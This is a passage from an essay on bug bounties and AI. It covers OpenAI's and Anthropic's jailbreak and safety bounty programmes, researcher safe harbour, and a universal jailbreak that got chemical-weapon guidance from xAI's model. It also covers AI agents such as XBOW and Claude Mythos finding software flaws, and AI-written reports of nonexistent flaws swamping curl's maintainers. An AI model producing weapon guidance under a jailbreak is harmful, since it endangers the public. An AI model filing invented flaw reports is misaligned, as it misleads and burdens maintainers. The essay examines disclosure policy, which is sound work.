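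In March OpenAI (2026) had also launched a public Safety Bug Bounty, which covers hijacked agents, leaks of the company's own information and ways to evade account bans. According to the forum post, it had rewarded only six reports since July 2025, apparently including a period before the public launch, and the recent average reward was $250, the minimum. OpenAI's security bounty had rewarded 409 vulnerabilities in about three years, Infosecurity Magazine reported. According to the post, the most likely explanation was that OpenAI's systems were already fairly robust, but low publicity or narrow rules may also have been reasons. Outsiders can't tell which explanation is right because OpenAI doesn't publish which reports it accepts or why.

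The public safety bounty still excludes jailbreaks. For problems the bounty does not list, OpenAI considers paying only if the report includes "actionable, discrete remediation steps", meaning specific things its engineers could do. This requirement is based on the objection OpenAI made in 2023. OpenAI also excludes jailbreaks and invented facts from its policy on CVE numbers, the public identifiers the security industry uses to track vulnerabilities.

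OpenAI has therefore kept its general view and opened separate channels for selected harms. This is still a concession, because in 2023 it had ruled the content of prompts and responses "strictly out of scope". OpenAI could offer the biology bounty once it had defined success narrowly enough for a judge to pass or fail each attempt. As with Snap's list of forbidden pictures, nobody gets paid for finding a danger the company hasn't thought of. OpenAI also still pays more for security bugs. According to Pogorelec (2026), in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*, it raised the top reward in its bug bounty to $172,000 in November 2026. That is more than three times the biology reward.

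### Reporting flaws that are not bugs

Several proposals retain reporting by outsiders without treating every harmful output as a bug. The DEF CON exercise tested one of them, a flaw disclosure scheme that Cattell had helped to write. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), by Shayne Longpre and colleagues, called for standard flaw reports, broad disclosure programmes with legal protection for researchers, and a shared system for passing reports to every company affected.

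Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and AI Security Institute took a more cautious line in 2025, proposing programmes for "safeguard bypasses", some paying bounties and others only receiving reports. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*, they advised developers to define the scope clearly, deal with the weaknesses they can find themselves before inviting outsiders, and make reports easy to track and reproduce. The agencies warned that triage could be expensive and that having a programme doesn't by itself make a model safer. They left open how to judge severity and how public the programmes should be, two of the questions companies and researchers disagree on most.

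Researchers also want AI companies to offer a safe harbour against account closures as well as lawsuits. McGregor and colleagues wanted this protection to apply even where a company has no reporting programme. In August 2026 such protection was still doubtful. Barton-Cooper and Gleave explained that probing a model for harmful outputs breaks the developers' usage rules. Security programmes often exclude jailbreaks, so their safe harbour may not cover the people who look for them.

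In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed xAI, now SpaceXAI, about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that its model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon. He received only an automatic reply. OpenAI and Anthropic accept reports of jailbreaks for biological and chemical weapons only from people they have admitted to their programmes, who must sign non-disclosure agreements that can last indefinitely. Some secrecy makes sense, since a working jailbreak is dangerous until the developer blocks it. But Anthropic's terms also cover jailbreaks it has already fixed, and keeping those secret mostly protects the company's reputation.

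Anthropic's newer programme for cyberattack jailbreaks of Fable 5, also on HackerOne, is much more open, though it pays nothing. Anyone can report a jailbreak without signing a non-disclosure agreement, publish it after agreeing the timing with Anthropic, and warn other companies whose models have the same weakness. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that Anthropic opened the programme because of pressure from the US government, since the company's programme for biological and chemical weapons remains closed.

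They want every developer to accept reports all year round, publish its grading rules and let researchers describe their work once a fix is in place. In the longer term they want an independent clearinghouse to take over, grading each jailbreak, alerting all the affected companies at once and paying the finder from a common fund. Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for developers and governments, so he has a professional interest in outside testing. Still, the proposal has a precedent in security, where the CERT Coordination Center has passed vulnerability reports between researchers and software companies since 1988. In July 2026 researchers from MIT, Stanford and other universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports of AI flaws to the same centre, though AI companies can still choose whether to respond.

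## When AI began to find the bugs, 2025 and 2026

When Mickos took over HackerOne in November 2015, he said in eWeek's *HackerOne Names Open-Source Veteran Marten Mickos as CEO* (2015) that he wanted a large crowd of hackers because they "can find bugs that no software or robot can find". In 2024 he told the NYSE that humans stand a level above AI and that "you always need a human in the loop".

The 2015 claim is about finding flaws, and the 2024 claim is mostly about judgement, such as deciding whether a finding is real and what to do about it. A machine could find more flaws than any person and still need someone to check its work. No number of machine finds could strictly refute the 2015 claim, because there might always be one more flaw that only a person would notice. But HackerOne's business depended on a more practical version of it, that machines couldn't find the flaws its customers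 paid for, and since 2025 that version has looked wrong.

### Machines that find flaws

In June 2025 an AI agent built by the company XBOW reached the top of HackerOne's US leaderboard. It tested live websites from the outside, as human hackers do, and according to XBOW's *The Road to Top 1* it submitted nearly 1,060 reports. Separate programs checked its findings. For example, if the agent reported that an attacker could make a site run code in a visitor's browser, a program opened the page and checked whether the code ran. Brendan Dolan-Gavitt, who leads XBOW, said in NYU Tandon's *An AI-driven pen tester became a top bug hunter on HackerOne* that there were good reasons "not to trust language models when they tell you there's a vulnerability".

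About half the XBOW reports that had received a verdict described new flaws that the owner accepted, although XBOW wrote that owners had confirmed every submission. By XBOW's own counts, owners had fixed 130 of the flaws and accepted another 303. Of the other reports, 208 were duplicates, 245 were classed as informative or not applicable, and 158 were still waiting for a decision.

XBOW's staff also reviewed each report before sending it, as HackerOne's policy required. In *Welcome, Hackbots*, HackerOne's co-founder Prins explained that a human expert must confirm whatever an AI agent finds, and that agents may not work fully autonomously "yet". Because XBOW's staff reviewed the reports partly to follow a rule, their doing so is weak evidence that XBOW needed human review.

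DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held the final of its AI Cyber Challenge in August 2025. The rules strictly prohibited human interaction and rewarded teams for proving that flaws existed and patching them correctly, according to Trail of Bits (2025), whose system came second. Seven AI systems searched 54 million lines of code, with four hours of cloud computing each, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Together they found 54 of the 63 flaws that the organisers had planted, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), although Schneier on Security's *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* calls the flaws they found new.

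Planting flaws made the results easy to check, but it also made the contest less like bounty hunting, where nobody knows what flaws exist. The 18 real flaws that the systems found are better evidence against Mickos's claim. The systems also repaired 43 of the planted flaws, which bounty hunters don't normally do. They took 45 minutes on average to submit a patch, and each task cost about $152. They found 86% of the planted flaws in the final, up from 37% in the semifinal a year earlier.

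In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered so good at finding and exploiting flaws that it at first gave access only to selected organisations. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) describe their method in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*. They put a program and its source code in an isolated environment and asked the model to find a vulnerability. The model read the code, ran the program to test its guesses, and wrote a report with a working demonstration. Many copies ran at once, each starting from a different file so that they would not all find the same bug. Another copy then judged whether each report was real and interesting, and human contractors checked the most serious ones before Anthropic told the software's maintainers.

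One find was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The flaw was in the code that tracks which pieces of data another computer has received. The code checked the end of each range of data but not the start. An attacker could send a start value so far out of range that the arithmetic overflowed. OpenBSD would then treat the same number as both below one limit and above another, try to write to memory that was no longer there, and crash.

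Anthropic found this flaw in a batch of a thousand runs that cost less than $20,000. This is close to the argument Mickos made to the Senate, with copies of a model in place of hackers. At under $20 a run, an owner can afford thousands. Giving each copy its own file also reduces overlap between runs, although copies of one model probably miss many of the same bugs.

The security writer Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, denied that Mythos was better at finding vulnerabilities than other models and criticised Anthropic for withholding details. Daniel Stenberg, the lead developer of curl, a data transfer tool built into phones, cars and most other connected devices, received a Mythos report listing five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. His team agreed with one, which it rated low in severity. But Stenberg (2026), in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, also wrote that earlier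 AI tools had led to between 200 and 300 bug fixes in curl in under a year, and that all modern AI models were good at this work. The critics disputed Anthropic's lead over its rivals, which doesn't support Mickos's 2015 claim. Stenberg's observation that he had not yet seen an AI report a new kind of vulnerability, only new examples of familiar kinds, supports it a little.

### More reports to reject

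Bounty hunters use the same tools, and so do people who know little about security. In May 2026 the Financial Times' *‘Never-ending’ AI slop strains corporate hacking reward schemes* reported that submissions to HackerOne had risen 76% in the year to March, while the share describing legitimate vulnerabilities had stayed at 25%. Both figures come from HackerOne and cover all reports, whether or not AI wrote them. HackerOne's rival Bugcrowd said that the number of reports it received had more than quadrupled within three weeks in March and that most were false.

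Even if the acceptance rate stays at 25%, a rise in reports leaves the people who read them with more to reject. Suppose a programme used to receive 1,000 reports a year, of which it accepted 250 and rejected 750. After a 76% rise, it receives 1,760, accepts 440 and rejects 1,320. The owner learns of 190 more flaws but has to reject 570 more reports. If each rejection takes an hour, the extra rejections take one person more than 14 weeks of full-time work.

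For any valid share v, the number of rejections for each valid report is

(1 − v) / v

If 25% of reports describe genuine vulnerabilities, a security team receives three invalid reports for every valid one. At 15% it receives nearly six, and at 5% it receives 19. Stenberg writes in *The end of the curl bug-bounty* that more than 15% of the reports to curl's bounty were genuine vulnerabilities in earlier years, but that the share fell below 5% in 2025. Each report occupied three or four members of curl's seven-person security team for between half an hour and three hours each. Some members had only about three hours a week for curl.

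### Why curl stopped paying

Stenberg ended curl's bug bounty on 31 January 2026. It had run since April 2019 with HackerOne's help, turned up 87 vulnerabilities and paid out more than $100,000. He still thought it had made curl better, but he blamed AI "slop" (plausible-looking reports of flaws that don't exist), worse reports from humans, and reporters who would rather argue about a finding than help fix it. He hoped that ending the payments would remove the incentive to make up flaws.

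But money can't be the whole explanation, because Ruby, Node and Rails, open-source projects that also paid bounties, had seen no meaningful rise in reports, according to HackerOne's data. Stenberg did not know why curl was more affected. He moved curl's reporting to GitHub, then returned to HackerOne about a month later without the rewards, according to Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026).

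The reports then became much better and more frequent. By May curl was receiving more than one a day, double the rate of 2025, and Stenberg called their quality "way higher than ever before" (quoted in Willison, 2026). Dropping the rewards may have put off the worst reporters, but AI tools were improving at the same time, so it is hard to say how much the decision helped. By November the project had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026, almost as many as in nearly seven years of paying for them. Some came from scans the project had agreed to, but plenty of people would clearly look for flaws in curl without a bounty.

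Good reports were exhausting too, since each one needed a proper investigation and often a fix. The curl maintainers accepted no vulnerability reports in July, and several other open-source projects followed their example. Stenberg (2026), in *What the bliss taught us*, wrote that the team felt relief within days and could work on the rest of the software again. His later post, *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*, announced an October release that would fix 22 flaws, including curl's first high-severity flaw since 2023.

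The software company Nextcloud suspended its bug bounty programme in April until it could find a way to filter submissions. Bugcrowd changed its submission policies to favour verified findings over speculative ones, according to Computing's *Bug bounty platforms battle rise in AI-slop reports*, and HackerOne introduced AI tools to help its customers check reports.

### Finding outruns fixing

By May 2026 Anthropic and about 50 partner organisations had found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities with Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) concluded that software security was now limited by how fast people could verify, disclose and patch flaws, rather than how fast they could find them. Some open-source maintainers had asked the company to report flaws more slowly.

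Anthropic (2026) reports that by 2 November its models had flagged 37,966 possible flaws in open-source software. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and judged 94% to be real, including some that had already been reported or that maintainers were unlikely to fix. Anthropic had sent maintainers 5,087 reports, more than half of them without an outside review. As far as it knew, maintainers had patched 629 of the reported flaws, or about one in eight. That share should rise because many of the reports are recent, but a patch protects only the people who install it.

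An attacker can use a flaw until the software's owner fixes it, so finding flaws doesn't protect anyone by itself. A project that can repair ten flaws a month will still repair only ten if it finds 100 instead of 50. The extra finds are useful mainly if the project can pick out the worst ones and fix those first, which requires reliable severity ratings.

AI has a mixed record on those ratings. In April, Anthropic's contractors agreed exactly with Mythos Preview's rating in 89% of the 198 reports they had reviewed. In September, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) compared Claude's ratings of published findings with those of the software's maintainers. Claude rated 91.5% of the findings that both had rated as high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% that way. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells data for ranking vulnerabilities,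 but the gap is large, and maintainers usually know better than a contractor how people use their software.

In November an Anthropic scanning service sent curl 45 reports of supposed vulnerabilities. Stenberg writes in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the maintainers confirmed five, all of low severity, and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. Three others were not bugs. The last report had the problem backwards, and its proposed fix would have created the vulnerability it described. Some of the other suggested patches were nearly right, but more often a person had to work out the fix.

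This supports Mickos's 2024 claim better than the leaderboard results do, but his "always" is still too strong. DARPA's systems proved and patched flaws with no human help, and Carlini and colleagues explain that a standard tool can confirm memory errors automatically. All 112 such bugs that Anthropic reported to Mozilla in the Firefox browser were real. Machines can already determine whether a program crashes, but they are less reliable at determining whether the crash matters.

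Software owners with paid staff also fix bugs faster. Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in a single version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview. The shortage is worst among the volunteers who maintain open-source software, much of which large companies use for free.

### What remains for the hackers

Kara Sprague, who succeeded Mickos at HackerOne, told the Financial Times that the company had recently seen more "higher quality" reports made with AI. She said the rise in AI-generated submissions was no strong reason to refuse them, because hackers were using AI to find more flaws. Bugcrowd's chief executive, Dave Gerry, said AI would never replace "that human creativity". Prins had answered "Absolutely not" to the question of whether AI agents were replacing researchers. Even XBOW agreed after its agent topped HackerOne's global leaderboard. Waisman (2025) wrote in *XBOW on HackerOne*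 that it would free human testers from routine work so they could look for less familiar flaws.

HackerOne and Bugcrowd sell access to human hackers, and XBOW wants to sell its product to teams that employ them, so all three had reason to be reassuring. They are right that AI makes skilled hackers more productive, but it does the same for unskilled people. Carlini and colleagues report that Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked Mythos Preview to find a serious flaw overnight and had a complete, working attack by morning. A software owner that can run such a model on its own code has less reason to pay an outsider to do so. It will still need people to check the results and repair the code, which bounties don't pay for. Mickos's human in the loop is increasingly the person who receives bug reports rather than the hackers he built his company around.

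This also weakens his comparison with an immune system, because hackers had always left the repair to the owner. That mattered less when flaws were hard to find, but in Anthropic's November figures, about seven reported flaws remained unpatched for every one that maintainers had fixed.

In the Schneier on Security essay, Schneier, Heather Adkins and Gadi Evron described something closer to an immune system: a "self-healing network" in which an organisation's own AI agents would find and patch flaws in the software it runs without waiting for the vendor. They called this speculation and warned that the patches might be wrong or incompatible with other software, and that liability was unclear. DARPA's contest showed that machines can do some of this work. But the backwards patch for curl would have created a vulnerability in sound code if a maintainer had not checked it.
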